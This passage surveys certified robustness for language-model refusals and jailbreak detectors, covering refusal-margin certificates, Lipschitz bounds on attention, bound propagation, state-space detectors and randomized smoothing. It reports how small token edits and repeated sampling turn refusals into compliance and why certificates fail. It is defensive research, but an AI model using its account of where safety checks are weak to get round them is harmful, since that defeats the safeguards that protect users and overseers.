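Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the bound was on an image classifier with ordinary training. The median certified distance was 0.012, while an attack's successful changes had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of the gap came from the calculated *L*, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. They estimated that even with an exact local constant, the certified distance would have been 1.8 times smaller than the attack's changes, though part of that remaining gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes that would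 have worked. When they trained the network to have large margins relative to *L*, the median certified distance rose to 1.02 and the overall gap shrank to a factor of 1.7.

A large margin guarantees robustness only when there is a bound on how fast the margin can change. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the ranking of the tokens on any prompt, so a system that picks the most likely token behaves as before. The margin rises from 8 to 80, *L* rises from 2 to 20, and the certified radius stays at seven. A small margin can also give a large radius if *L* is small enough. With a *D* of 1.5, a margin of 0.5 and an *L* of 0.1 give a certified radius of eleven tokens. In the extreme case, a model that gives every prompt the same refusal logits has an *L* of zero and an unlimited radius, like the detector that flags everything. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method produces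 such constant functions when the target radius is too large.

Li and colleagues found large margins in models that were easy to break. On 50 unaltered harmful prompts, the mean margin was 9.0 for Mistral-7B, 13.6 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Before safety training, the same models had mean margins of 1.6 to 2.6. A margin of 9 makes the leading refusal token about 8,000 times as likely as the leading compliance token, and a margin of 15.7 makes it more than six million times as likely. Among prompts that started with a positive margin, small edits that kept the text readable turned the margin negative on 92% for Mistral, 84% for Qwen and 80% for Llama. The edits failed slightly more often on models with larger margins, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

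### From the first token to the whole answer

So far the margin concerns only the first token of the answer. Even with a positive margin, the model may start with a token on neither list, such as "The". A listed refusal token may also start an answer that complies, since "I" begins both "I can't help with that" and "I can explain how".

To certify more of the answer, we need a margin at every step. We take the model's refusal of the original prompt and, at each step, subtract the highest logit among all other tokens in the vocabulary from the logit of the chosen token. If the first margin exceeds the largest reduction that *k* substitutions can cause, every variant of the prompt with up to *k* substitutions produces the same first token. The model then computes the second token from the altered prompt and the same first token, so we can check the second margin in the same way, and so on.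 For example, if the margins at three successive steps are 8, 5 and 2, with *L* at 2 and *D* at 1.5 throughout, they certify seven, two and zero substitutions. The radius for the three-token opening is the smallest of these, zero.

This is stricter than necessary, because many different wordings refuse equally well. If a model gives "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" nearly equal scores, the margin at that step is small, although both lead to a refusal. Allowing either token would avoid the problem, but the verifier would then have to check the next step after each of them, and the number of openings to check would multiply with every step.

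If the system samples its tokens, even a certified margin leaves some chance of compliance. With only two options, softmax gives compliance a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{s}}$$

A margin of 8 leaves about a 0.03% chance of a compliant opening, and a margin of 2 leaves about 12%. Even a small chance helps an attacker who can send the same prompt many times. At a margin of 8, a thousand independent attempts have about a 28% chance of producing at least one compliant opening. When the compliance list has several tokens, the others may be nearly as likely as the top one, so with four tokens the bound at a margin of 8 rises to about 0.13% per attempt.

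The certificate of seven tokens in the worked example offers little protection under sampling. After seven substitutions, the guaranteed margin is only 0.06, which allows a compliance probability of 48%. To keep that probability below 1%, the margin has to stay above 4.6 after the changes:

$$s(x) - L\sqrt{k}\,D > \ln 99 \approx 4.6$$

With a margin of 8, an *L* of 2 and a *D* of 1.5, only one substitution satisfies this.

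A detector that replies with a single token, "harmful" or "benign", avoids most of these difficulties because there is only one step, the margin is the difference between two logits, and the operator can compare probabilities directly instead of sampling. Lowering the threshold τ also helps, because the probability of "harmful" is at least τ when the margin is at least $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, which is zero for a threshold of 0.5 and about −2.2 for a threshold of 0.1. In the worked example, the lower threshold raises the certified radius from seven tokens to eleven but also causes more false alarms. A detector that averages its verdicts over altered copies of the prompt uses a share of votes instead of the logit margin.

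### Measured margins and harmful answers

A certificate for the first-token margin is useful only if the margin predicts what the model goes on to write. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful prompts on each of four models. They reported the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger margin than a randomly chosen answered one. It is 0.5 for an uninformative measure and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC pooled across the four models was 0.84, but it varied widely between models.

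| Model | Prompts refused | Prompts answered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74 | 26 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79 | 21 | 0.66 |

The refusal rate rose steadily with the margin, from 0% when the margin was negative to 94% when it was above 20, but a margin of zero does not separate refusals from answers well. The four models answered 107 of the 400 prompts. In a separate test on 50 prompts from the same benchmark, the same models had positive margins in 197 of 200 cases. If the two samples are comparable, many answers to harmful prompts began from a positive margin. The ambiguous "I" on the refusal list may partly explain this.

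Proving that the margin stays above zero therefore does not prove that the model will refuse. Requiring the margin to stay above 20 would come closer, but the mean margins on unaltered prompts were between 9.0 and 15.7, so most prompts would fail that requirement before an attacker changed anything.

The margin condition also errs in the other direction, because edits that turn the margin negative often fail to produce a harmful answer. Li and colleagues examined 167 answers that models gave after small edits of this kind. A language model judge rated 18% of them harmful, 30% partly harmful and 52% harmless. The share rated harmful or partly harmful ranged from 29% for Qwen3-4B to 65% for Mistral-7B. The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harm that came later. A certificate that rules out negative margins therefore also rules out many edits that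 would have done no harm.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of jailbreak on four models, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination, and recorded the margin at each step of the 720 answers. Their margin is the compliance score minus the refusal score. Each score averages the ten highest values on its word list instead of using only the strongest token, so the margins are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. In separating successful attacks from failed ones, the margin before any output had an AUC of 0.68. Averaging the margin over the first five tokens raised the AUC to 0.77, and using the step at which refusal first overtook compliance gave 0.78. A simple check for refusal keywords reached 0.75.

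In 40% of the failed attacks, the scores favoured compliance before the first token but favoured refusal on average over the answer. This happened in only 8% of the successful attacks. A certificate based only on the sign of the first margin would have counted those failed attacks as successful.

The pooled figures combine twelve pairings of model and attack, across which the AUC of the margin before any output ranged from 0.51, close to chance, to 0.94. Computing the AUC within each pairing and averaging the results changes the ranking. The average margin over the whole answer then has the highest AUC, at 0.75, followed by the average over the first five tokens at 0.72, the margin before any output at 0.71 and the margin at the crossing step at 0.68. Some of the apparent advantage of the early steps therefore reflects differences between models and attacks. On this evidence, extending a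 certificate from the first token to the first five could only shrink the radius, and would add little information about whether a particular answer is harmful.

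## Bounding how far a transformer's logits can move

The margin condition needs a Lipschitz constant *L* that limits how fast the refusal margin can change. Training does not provide one, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) point out in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Verifiers therefore use a larger number that they can prove valid, which shrinks the certified radius.

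### Multiplying the layers

A model applies its layers in sequence. If the first layer stretches a change in its input by at most a factor of 2, and the second by at most 3, the two together stretch it by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore a valid constant for the whole model:

$$L \le L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_m$$

Each layer's Lipschitz constant is easy to find in a simple network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

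A transformer layer adds an update to its input, turning *x* into $x + \varphi(x)$. Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of this kind of block by one plus the constant of φ, because a change in *x* passes through unaltered and the update can add to it. Even an update with a constant of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.5. Over 32 layers, the depth of Llama-3.1-8B, the product is $1.5^{32}$, or about 430,000. Each layer usually contains two updates, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network. If both have a constant of 0.5, the product rises to about 190 billion.

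In the earlier example, the margin is 8 and embeddings are at most 1.5 apart. With the smaller figure, the bound allows a single substitution to lower that margin by about 650,000. Certifying one token requires an overall factor of at most 5.3, or about 1.05 for each of the 32 layers.

The product overestimates the true constant because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change by its maximum factor. Suppose one layer doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the original vector, so their true constant is 1. With 32 such alternating layers, the product is about 4.3 billion and the true constant is still 1. The formula for residual blocks has the same weakness. If the update is $\varphi(x) = -0.5x$, the block halves every change,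 but the formula gives a factor of 1.5.

Brau and colleagues point out that even an accurate estimate of *L* may give a small certified radius, because ordinary training is not designed to keep the decision boundary away from the inputs.

### Why attention has no global constant

For attention, the layer that mixes information between positions, there is no factor to put into the product unless we restrict the inputs. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence. In the simplest case, with one attention head, the output at position *i* is

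$$f_i = V\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i^\top A^\top x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i^\top A^\top x_k}}$$

where *V* and *A* are matrices of learned weights. The tokens appear twice, once in the average and once in the dot products that set the weights $P_{ij}$. A small change to one token can therefore redirect attention from one distant vector to another.

Three tokens that are single numbers, 0, *M* and −*M*, show the effect when *A* and *V* both equal 1. The first token has a dot product of zero with all three, so it gives them equal weight and its output is 0. If *M* is 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 puts most of the weight on the second token, and the output rises to about 5.8. The slope at the starting point is $(1 + 2M^2)/3$, which is 1 for *M* = 1, 67 for *M* = 10 and 6,667 for *M* = 100, so no single number bounds it for all *M*.

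Kim and colleagues proved that the slope of the output is unbounded in every standard dot-product attention layer whose weight matrices are not zero. When a token's vector is zero, it attends equally to all positions, and the slope of its output contains the variance of the other tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. Adding constant terms to the dot products or switching between the usual measures of vector length does not make the slope bounded.

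### Attention on a bounded region

If no token vector is longer than some radius *R*, the slope can't grow forever. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for this case. For masked attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, as in models that generate text, the constant for a sequence of *n* tokens is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (n+1) + n}$$

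where $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ are spectral norms. The version for unmasked attention has $4n+1$ in place of $n+1$. The bound grows roughly with the square of the radius and the square root of the number of tokens. The table shows its value when both norms are 1.

| Radius *R* | 9 tokens | 99 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 2 | 23 | 71 |
| 21.5 | 2,500 | 8,000 |

The last radius is close to the average length that Castin and colleagues found for vectors entering one masked attention layer of BERT, an older 12-layer language model. They also estimated a lower bound on $\|A\|R^2$, which was roughly 100 to 1,000 on real text in BERT and GPT-2. Even if $\|A\|R^2$ is only 100, the bound for one head with nine tokens and $\|V\| = 1$ is about 550. A factor of 500 in each of 32 layers would give a product of about $10^{86}$, far above the earlier figure of 430,000. The bound for several heads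 combined is the sum of their individual bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

No proof can remove the growth with the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues showed that when *V* leaves vectors unchanged, the constant on the region is at least half the square root of $n-1$ for all sequence lengths that occur in practice. They also built inputs for trained BERT models whose local constants grew at that rate. On ordinary text from *Alice in Wonderland*, with up to 100 tokens, the constant grew more slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens. At that rate, a text 16 times as long has about twice the constant, whereas square-root growth would give four times. In trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than the square root, apparently because longer inputs also had token vectors with larger norms.

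The dependence on the radius comes from rare arrangements of the token vectors. For almost any arrangement, as the vectors grow, attention at each position concentrates on a single token, and the local constant falls to at most about $\|V\|\sqrt{n}$. For 99 tokens and a norm of 1, this is about 10, compared with 8,000 in the table. Castin and colleagues consider this limit too simple a model of real attention, which usually spreads its weight over several tokens. A verifier also has to cover the exceptions, where two tokens nearly tie for the most attention, unless it can show that no allowed change brings the input close to such a tie.

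Other bounds use more information about the input. Luo and colleagues compare two bounds. The one by Hu and colleagues contains the factor $n(n+1)$, so it is much larger for long prompts. The more recent one, by Yudin and colleagues, includes the slope of the softmax at the given input, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the attention. But a certificate needs the largest slope over the whole region of allowed changes, so a small slope at the original prompt is not enough.

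### Layer normalisation and the distance between tokens

In a real transformer, layer normalisation bounds the inputs to attention. It subtracts the mean of each token's vector, divides by the standard deviation and applies learned scaling, so the result cannot be longer than some *R* that depends only on the learned parameters. RMSNorm, a common simpler version, divides the vector by its length. Castin and colleagues note that we can then absorb the scaling into the attention weights and use their bound with *R* equal to 1.

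The verifier also has to bound the normalisation step. As Brau and colleagues point out, its gain diverges as the variance within a token's vector approaches zero. For example, the token vector (0.01, −0.01) has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Before any learned scaling, normalisation turns it into (1, −1), and turns its opposite, (−0.01, 0.01), into (−1, 1). The inputs are about 0.03 apart and the outputs about 2.8 apart, a hundredfold increase. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but with a typical constant of 0.00001, the gain can still reach about 316. RMSNorm has the same problem with very short vectors. Using the attention bound with *R* equal to 1 leaves this gain out.

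Token embeddings are also far apart compared with the distances these bounds can certify. As a rough guide to scale, Castin and colleagues found that the vectors entering BERT's first attention layer had an average length of about 15.5. Two vectors of that length are about 22 apart if they are perpendicular, and about 7 apart if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. With a margin of 8, certifying a substitution that moves the input by 22 requires an *L* below 0.36, and one that moves it by 7 requires an *L* below about 1.1. Small differences in each number can add up to a large distance. For example, two embeddings of 4,096 numbers that differ by 0.02 in every number are 1.28 apart.

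### Pushing a set of inputs through the network

A verifier can start with the set of allowed inputs and calculate which values each neuron can take, instead of summarising each layer in one constant. This calculation depends only on how the network behaves near this prompt.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, stores a lowest and a highest value for every number. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "forge" had the embedding (3, 1), "copy" (3, 2) and "bake" (0, 5). If an attacker may use any of the three, the method stores the range 0 to 3 for the first number and 1 to 5 for the second. These ranges form a box that also contains (0, 1), which is none of the three embeddings, but the verifier must treat it as a possible input.

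More slack enters as the box passes through the network. Consider a network with one input *x*, which substitutions can move anywhere between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad s = a - b - 0.5$$

Here *s* is the margin. The first neuron, *a*, ranges from 1 to 3, and the second, *b*, ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b* and gets a lowest margin of 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it can't certify the decision. But *a* is lowest when *x* is −1 and *b* is highest when *x* is 1, so the two can't occur together. The true margin is between 0.5 and 1.5.

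A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. The first neuron always equals $x+2$ here. The second bends at zero, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines, and the upper line is $b \le (x+1)/2$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$s \ge (x+2) - \frac{x+1}{2} - 0.5 = \frac{x}{2} + 1$$

which is at least 0.5 for every allowed *x*. This certifies the decision, and the lower bound happens to be exact.

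A zonotope stores similar information by writing every number as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here *x* is one unknown, and the bend in the second neuron introduces another, *e*, so that $b = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e$. The margin becomes $0.5x + 1.25 - 0.25e$, which ranges from 0.5 to 2. The lower end is exact and the upper end is 0.5 too high. Both neurons depend on the same *x*, so part of the uncertainty cancels when the verifier subtracts one from the other.

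Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies uncertain numbers together. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as unrelated gives −1 to 1. A transformer computes many such products in every layer and then passes them through softmax. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that the errors build up across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative.

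Having to cover every choice of positions adds to the verifier's work. To certify a 20-token prompt against any two substitutions, the verifier can run once for each of the 190 pairs of positions, letting only those two tokens vary. It can instead run once with all 20 tokens free to vary, but then it has to prove the much stronger statement that replacing the entire prompt would not change the decision.

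### What these methods certified on text

Early work kept the problem manageable by limiting replacements to short lists. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia and colleagues, 2019) used interval bounds to train and verify models that classify film reviews and judge whether one sentence follows from another. An attacker could change every word at once, but only to a few similar words. The models were small bag-of-words, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the best were roughly 75% accurate under these substitutions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied interval bounds to small convolutional classifiers, allowing a limited number of typing errors or synonym swaps.

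In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi and colleagues (2020) extended linear relaxations to attention. They verified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, certifying how far the embeddings of one or two words could move, but not that those words could be replaced arbitrarily. They tightened the bounds by leaving out the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes on transformers with up to 12 layers. Their average certified distances were 28 times those of the previous best method, and they certified some sentences against replacing every word with any of its listed synonyms.

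Those guarantees are useful for sentiment classification, where a synonym should leave the label unchanged, but a jailbreak can use any token in the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context. Extending the lists to the whole vocabulary would greatly enlarge the starting set, and current chatbots are far larger than any of these models.

### Certificates that begin near the output

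Two projects from 2026 avoid the build-up of error by analysing only the last part of the model. Kezins and colleagues studied detectors that reduce a prompt to one hidden vector, take a weighted sum of its numbers and convert that sum to a score between 0 and 1. They trained three detectors, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 texts labelled harmful through each. They drew boxes around the resulting vectors and checked whether every point in a box scored above the detector's threshold.

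The verifier can find the lowest score in the box quickly and exactly, because it is always at a corner. For each number in the vector, the verifier takes the lower limit if the weight is positive and the upper limit if it is negative. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, and two harmful prompts have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4). Both have a weighted sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The smallest box containing them also contains (1, 4), which has a weighted sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails verification even though the detector flags both prompts.

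Every configuration Kezins and colleagues tested failed, with one box or several smaller ones and at both thresholds. Empty corners like the one in the example could have produced this result on their own. But some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the thresholds, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. Any box containing such a text must fail. To that extent, the proof confirms misses that running the detectors on the same texts already reveals.

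A box that passed would also have covered only a limited share of harmful texts. A single box for the Llama detector contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing, even though this detector was the most accurate of the three and caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate performance test. Kezins and colleagues suggest that its representations of harm are too spread out to enclose tightly.

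They also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold. The shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, rising to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT at lower thresholds. An attacker, however, can search for prompts in the remaining share instead of drawing them at random from the distribution.

None of this gives a certified radius in tokens. The violating points are hidden vectors that Kezins and colleagues cannot convert back into text, and some may not correspond to any prompt. The method also does not limit how far one substitution can move the hidden vector. To certify a radius of two, a verifier would have to prove that every variant within two substitutions lands inside a certified box, which requires computing bounds through all the transformer layers that the method skips.

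Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, start slightly earlier, at the vector entering the second-to-last layer. Their main aim is to repair a classifier by changing that layer's weights until it labels a chosen set of altered texts correctly by a minimum margin. The repaired model then comes with a certified distance, the margin divided by 2*L*, where *L* is the product of only two spectral norms. (Because this *L* bounds the whole logit vector, the factor √2 would suffice and would make every distance about 41% larger.)

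With so few layers, the product is small enough to give certified distances above zero. On sentiment classification, the median certified distance was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger weight changes that BERT needed. But even before the repair, BERT's layer had a spectral norm of about 13.4, compared with 2.2 for DistilBERT.

They also added random disturbances to the hidden vectors and found that labels first flipped at 25 to 400 times the certified distance. They conclude that the true robustness is much greater than the certified one. Random tests can't establish that, because they may miss the shortest route to the boundary. Each vector has 768 dimensions, and in most random directions a disturbance must be more than 28 times the shortest distance to reach a flat boundary, if it reaches it at all. Part of the measured gap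 may therefore come from the test rather than from a loose bound.

The certificate covers changes to the hidden vector, but an attacker changes tokens, which affect that vector only after passing through all the earlier layers. The proof does not rule out a single substitution moving the vector by more than 0.211. The experiments also covered only sentiment and textual entailment, not harmful prompts.

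### Networks built to have small constants

Layers can also be designed so that the product of their constants does not grow with depth. Brau and colleagues describe networks in which no layer has a constant above 1, so the product never exceeds 1. Many of these networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Training can penalise matrices that stray from orthogonality, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. Alternatives are to compute the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or to restrict each update to orthogonal matrices.

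In the earlier example, a constant of 1 for the logit vector was enough to certify 14 substitutions at a margin of 8. With that constant, the model would also have to refuse the pharmacist's question about verifying a signature, because one substitution could lower the margin by at most √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1, leaving at least 5.9.

Transformers need a different kind of attention for this approach. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between two token vectors, after applying the same transformation to both. They proved that this L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any magnitude. Their bound still grows with the number of tokens, slightly faster than its square root. With 64-dimensional attention heads, the bound's length-dependent part rises from about 1.9 for nine tokens to about 74 for a thousand, before multiplying by the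 weight norms.

Dividing the output of ordinary attention by a bound on its Lipschitz constant would also give a constant of 1. But the bound must hold for the longest prompt the model accepts, and Castin and colleagues warn that dividing by a bound valid for any length would severely weaken the layer on short sequences. Brau and colleagues describe LipsFormer, which replaces attention scores, normalisation and residual connections with versions that have finite constants. They see these designs as more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

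State-space models offer a simpler structure to analyse. They read tokens one at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers, the state. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied a small linear version that multiplies the old state by a matrix *A* and adds the new token's embedding multiplied by a matrix *B*. If an attacker can shift every number in every embedding by up to δ, the uncertainty $r_t$ in the state after *t* tokens satisfies

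$$r_t \le \|A\|_\infty\, r_{t-1} + \delta\,\|B\|_\infty$$

where $\|A\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of *A*. When it is below 1, old uncertainty shrinks at every step and the total never exceeds $\delta\|B\|_\infty/(1-\|A\|_\infty)$. For example, if $\|A\|_\infty$ is 0.5 and each token adds 0.1, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and 0.175, and levels off at 0.2. If $\|A\|_\infty$ is 1.5, the bound passes 660 after 20 tokens.

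Thapliyal added a training penalty that pushes $\|A\|_\infty$ below 1. On a set of toxic comments, the share of examples with a certificate rose from 41% to 59%. The condition $\|A\|_\infty < 1$ is sufficient for certification but not necessary, although Thapliyal presents it as the exact threshold. For example, suppose the state has two numbers, and each update sets the first to twice the old value of the second, sets the second to zero, and then adds the new token. Then $\|A\|_\infty$ is 2, but any disturbance disappears after two further steps.

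These certificates cover shifts in embeddings, and Thapliyal notes that relating them to text edits requires a separate calibration. A general guarantee for token changes is hard to give because the shift applies to every token at once. A δ large enough to cover any replacement of any token would also cover every other prompt of the same length, harmful or not, so a detector certified at that δ would give them all the same label. A smaller δ covers only replacements whose embeddings are close to the original in every coordinate.

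The same study trained a larger jailbreak detector, with two state-space layers that take token embeddings from Mamba-130M as input. It detected 99.4% and 98.8% of harmful prompts on two benchmarks it had not trained on. However, the proof applies only to the small linear classifier. The larger detector also contains layer normalisation, so keeping its state matrix small is not enough to bound its score.

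A logistic regression on the average of the same embeddings matched or beat the larger detector on every measure. Thapliyal argues that the state-space design is still worth having because such simple classifiers offer no formal certificate, but this one is easy to certify exactly against substitutions. Its logit is a weighted sum averaged over the tokens, so each replacement changes it by an amount that does not depend on the others. A verifier can find the most damaging replacement at each position by checking the vocabulary once, then add up the largest drops until the total reaches the margin. The certified radius therefore equals the true radius. For example, if the margin is 3 and the six largest drops are each 0.5, the detector survives any five substitutions and fails at six.

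## Certifying by averaging over altered copies of the prompt

Methods that compute bounds layer by layer have certified only small or specially built networks. Randomised smoothing gives a bound without analysing the network. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the detector on each, and uses the share judged harmful as the score. An attacker who changes a few tokens affects only some of the copies, which limits how far the score can fall. This reasoning holds for any detector, including a commercial model whose weights are secret.

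Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the method for image classifiers in 2019, using copies altered by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. A token cannot change slightly, so text versions of the method mask or replace tokens instead.

### The average as a score

Suppose the noise masks each of the nine tokens in the forgery request independently, with probability 0.1. About 39% of the copies then contain no mask, and the others have gaps, such as "How do I ___ a doctor's signature?" If the detector labels 951 of 1,000 copies harmful, the score is about 0.951. The exact score is the average over every possible copy *z*, weighted by how likely the noise is to produce it:

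$$g(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, f(z)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the noise turns the prompt *x* into the copy *z*, and $f(z)$ is 1 if the detector labels the copy harmful and 0 if benign. The clean detection rate, $p_A$, is the value of $g$ on the original harmful prompt. The smoothed detector flags a prompt when its score is at least τ.

The margin condition still applies, but the margin is now $p_A - \tau$, and the proof has to bound how much *d* substitutions can reduce it. That bound depends on the noise, which the defender chooses, so the verifier does not need the network's Lipschitz constant.

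### The masking bound

Suppose an attacker replaces "forge" with "copy". If the noise masks that position, the original and attacked prompts produce the same altered copy with the same probability. Otherwise, the detector receives "copy" instead of "forge", and the proof allows any output. If the attacker changes *d* positions, the two prompts share only the altered copies in which the noise masks all *d* of them, which happens with probability $\beta^d$, where β is the noise rate.

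Let *S* be the set of shared copies and *x'* the attacker's prompt. Then

$$g(x') \;\ge\; \sum_{z \in S} p(z \mid x')\, f(z) \;=\; \sum_{z \in S} p(z \mid x)\, f(z) \;\ge\; p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The first step leaves out the unshared copies, which can only add to the score. The middle step holds because both prompts produce each shared copy with the same probability. In the last step, the copies outside *S* make up $1 - \beta^d$ of the original prompt's copies, so they contribute at most that much to $p_A$.

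With β at 0.1 and $p_A$ at 0.951, one substitution can lower the score by at most 0.9, which leaves at least 0.051. Two substitutions can lower it by up to 0.99, more than the whole score, so the certificate guarantees nothing for two. The value 0.951 is realistic, since it is the average lower bound on $p_A$ that Chen and colleagues obtained for masking with three detectors.

A guaranteed score of 0.051 is useful only if the threshold is lower still. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so their smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. The certified radius is then the largest whole number *d* for which

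$$d \le \frac{\log(1 - p_A + \tau)}{\log \beta}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 1.3, so the radius is one. If τ were 0.1 or 0.5, the radius would be zero. The table shows the clean detection rate needed for each radius at their threshold.

| Substitutions | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90005 | 0.75005 | 0.50005 |
| 2 | 0.99005 | 0.93755 | 0.75005 |
| 3 | 0.99905 | 0.98442 | 0.87505 |
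| 4 | 0.99995 | 0.99614 | 0.93755 |
| 5 | impossible | 0.99907 | 0.96880 |

Even with a perfect detection rate, the guaranteed score after *d* substitutions is only $\beta^d$, so improving the detector cannot raise the radius above a fixed limit. At this threshold, the limit is 4 substitutions for a noise rate of 0.1, 7 for 0.25 and 14 for 0.5.

More noise looks better in the table, but it also hides the words that make a request harmful. Suppose "forge" is the only such word, and the detector flags a copy exactly when "forge" is visible in it. Then $p_A$ is $1-\beta$. One substitution can lower $p_A$ by as much as $1-\beta$, so the certified radius is zero at every noise rate. A radius of zero is correct here, because replacing "forge" with "verify" makes the request harmless. When Chen and colleagues tried a range of noise rates on whole prompts, the average radius was largest at the lowest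 rate, 0.1.

Images do not have this problem to the same degree. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the guaranteed score after a change of size *d* is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p_A$ at only 0.6 and an ordinary threshold of 0.5, this certifies a distance of about 0.25σ. Chen and colleagues point out that in text even a $p_A$ of 0.9 may certify nothing when β is 0.1. A small shift leaves two clouds of Gaussian noise almost on top of each other, whereas a single substitution leaves only a tenth of the masked copies in common.

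### Replacing tokens at random

The noise can also replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues call this the uniform kernel and masking the absorbing kernel. With replacement, any altered copy can come from either prompt, but some copies are much more likely to come from one than the other, so the proof has to account for these probabilities. Chen and colleagues treat SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters at random, as random replacement applied to characters. The SmoothLLM designers' own guarantee depends on an extra assumption.

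A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how. Suppose the noise replaces each token with probability 0.3, so each of the three alternatives has probability 0.1. The attacker changes one token. A copy can then have three kinds of token at the changed position:

| Token in the copy | Share of the original's copies | Share of the attacked prompt's copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
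| One of the two other tokens | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

Suppose $p_A$ is 0.8. The attacked prompt's lowest possible score comes from the worst detector that still flags 80% of the original's copies. This detector flags the copies that the attacked prompt rarely produces. Flagging every copy with the original token accounts for 0.7 of the required 0.8 and adds only 0.1 to the attacked prompt's score. The remaining 0.1 has to come from copies with one of the two other tokens, which add another 0.1 to that score. The attacked prompt therefore scores at least 0.2. Masking at the same noise rate and $p_A$ would guarantee only 0.1.

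This is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses items, or parts of items, by weight and value. Each copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original prompt and whose value is its probability under the attacked prompt. The packer has to reach a total weight of exactly $p_A$ with as little value as possible, and does so by taking items in order of their ratio of value to weight, lowest first, and splitting the last one if necessary. If a solution used some of a high-ratio item while part of a lower-ratio item was still available, replacing a little of the first with an equal weight of the second would lower the total value and keep the total weight the same.

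For *d* substitutions, listing every possible copy would be hopeless, but copies with the same ratio can form a single group. Only the changed positions matter, because the noise treats the unchanged ones identically in both prompts. If a copy differs from the original at *i* of the changed positions and from the attacked prompt at *j* of them, its ratio is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{j-i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{|\mathcal{V}|-1}$$

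where α is the probability that the noise inserts one particular replacement token. Two changed positions with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allow about 2.5 billion combinations, which fall into just six groups. The weight of a group is

$$\binom{d}{i}\binom{i}{d-j}\,(|\mathcal{V}|-2)^{\,i+j-d}\,\alpha^i\,(1-\beta)^{d-i}$$

The binomial coefficients count the ways to choose which positions keep the original token and which take the attacker's, and the power of $|\mathcal{V}|-2$ counts the ways to fill the remaining positions with other tokens.

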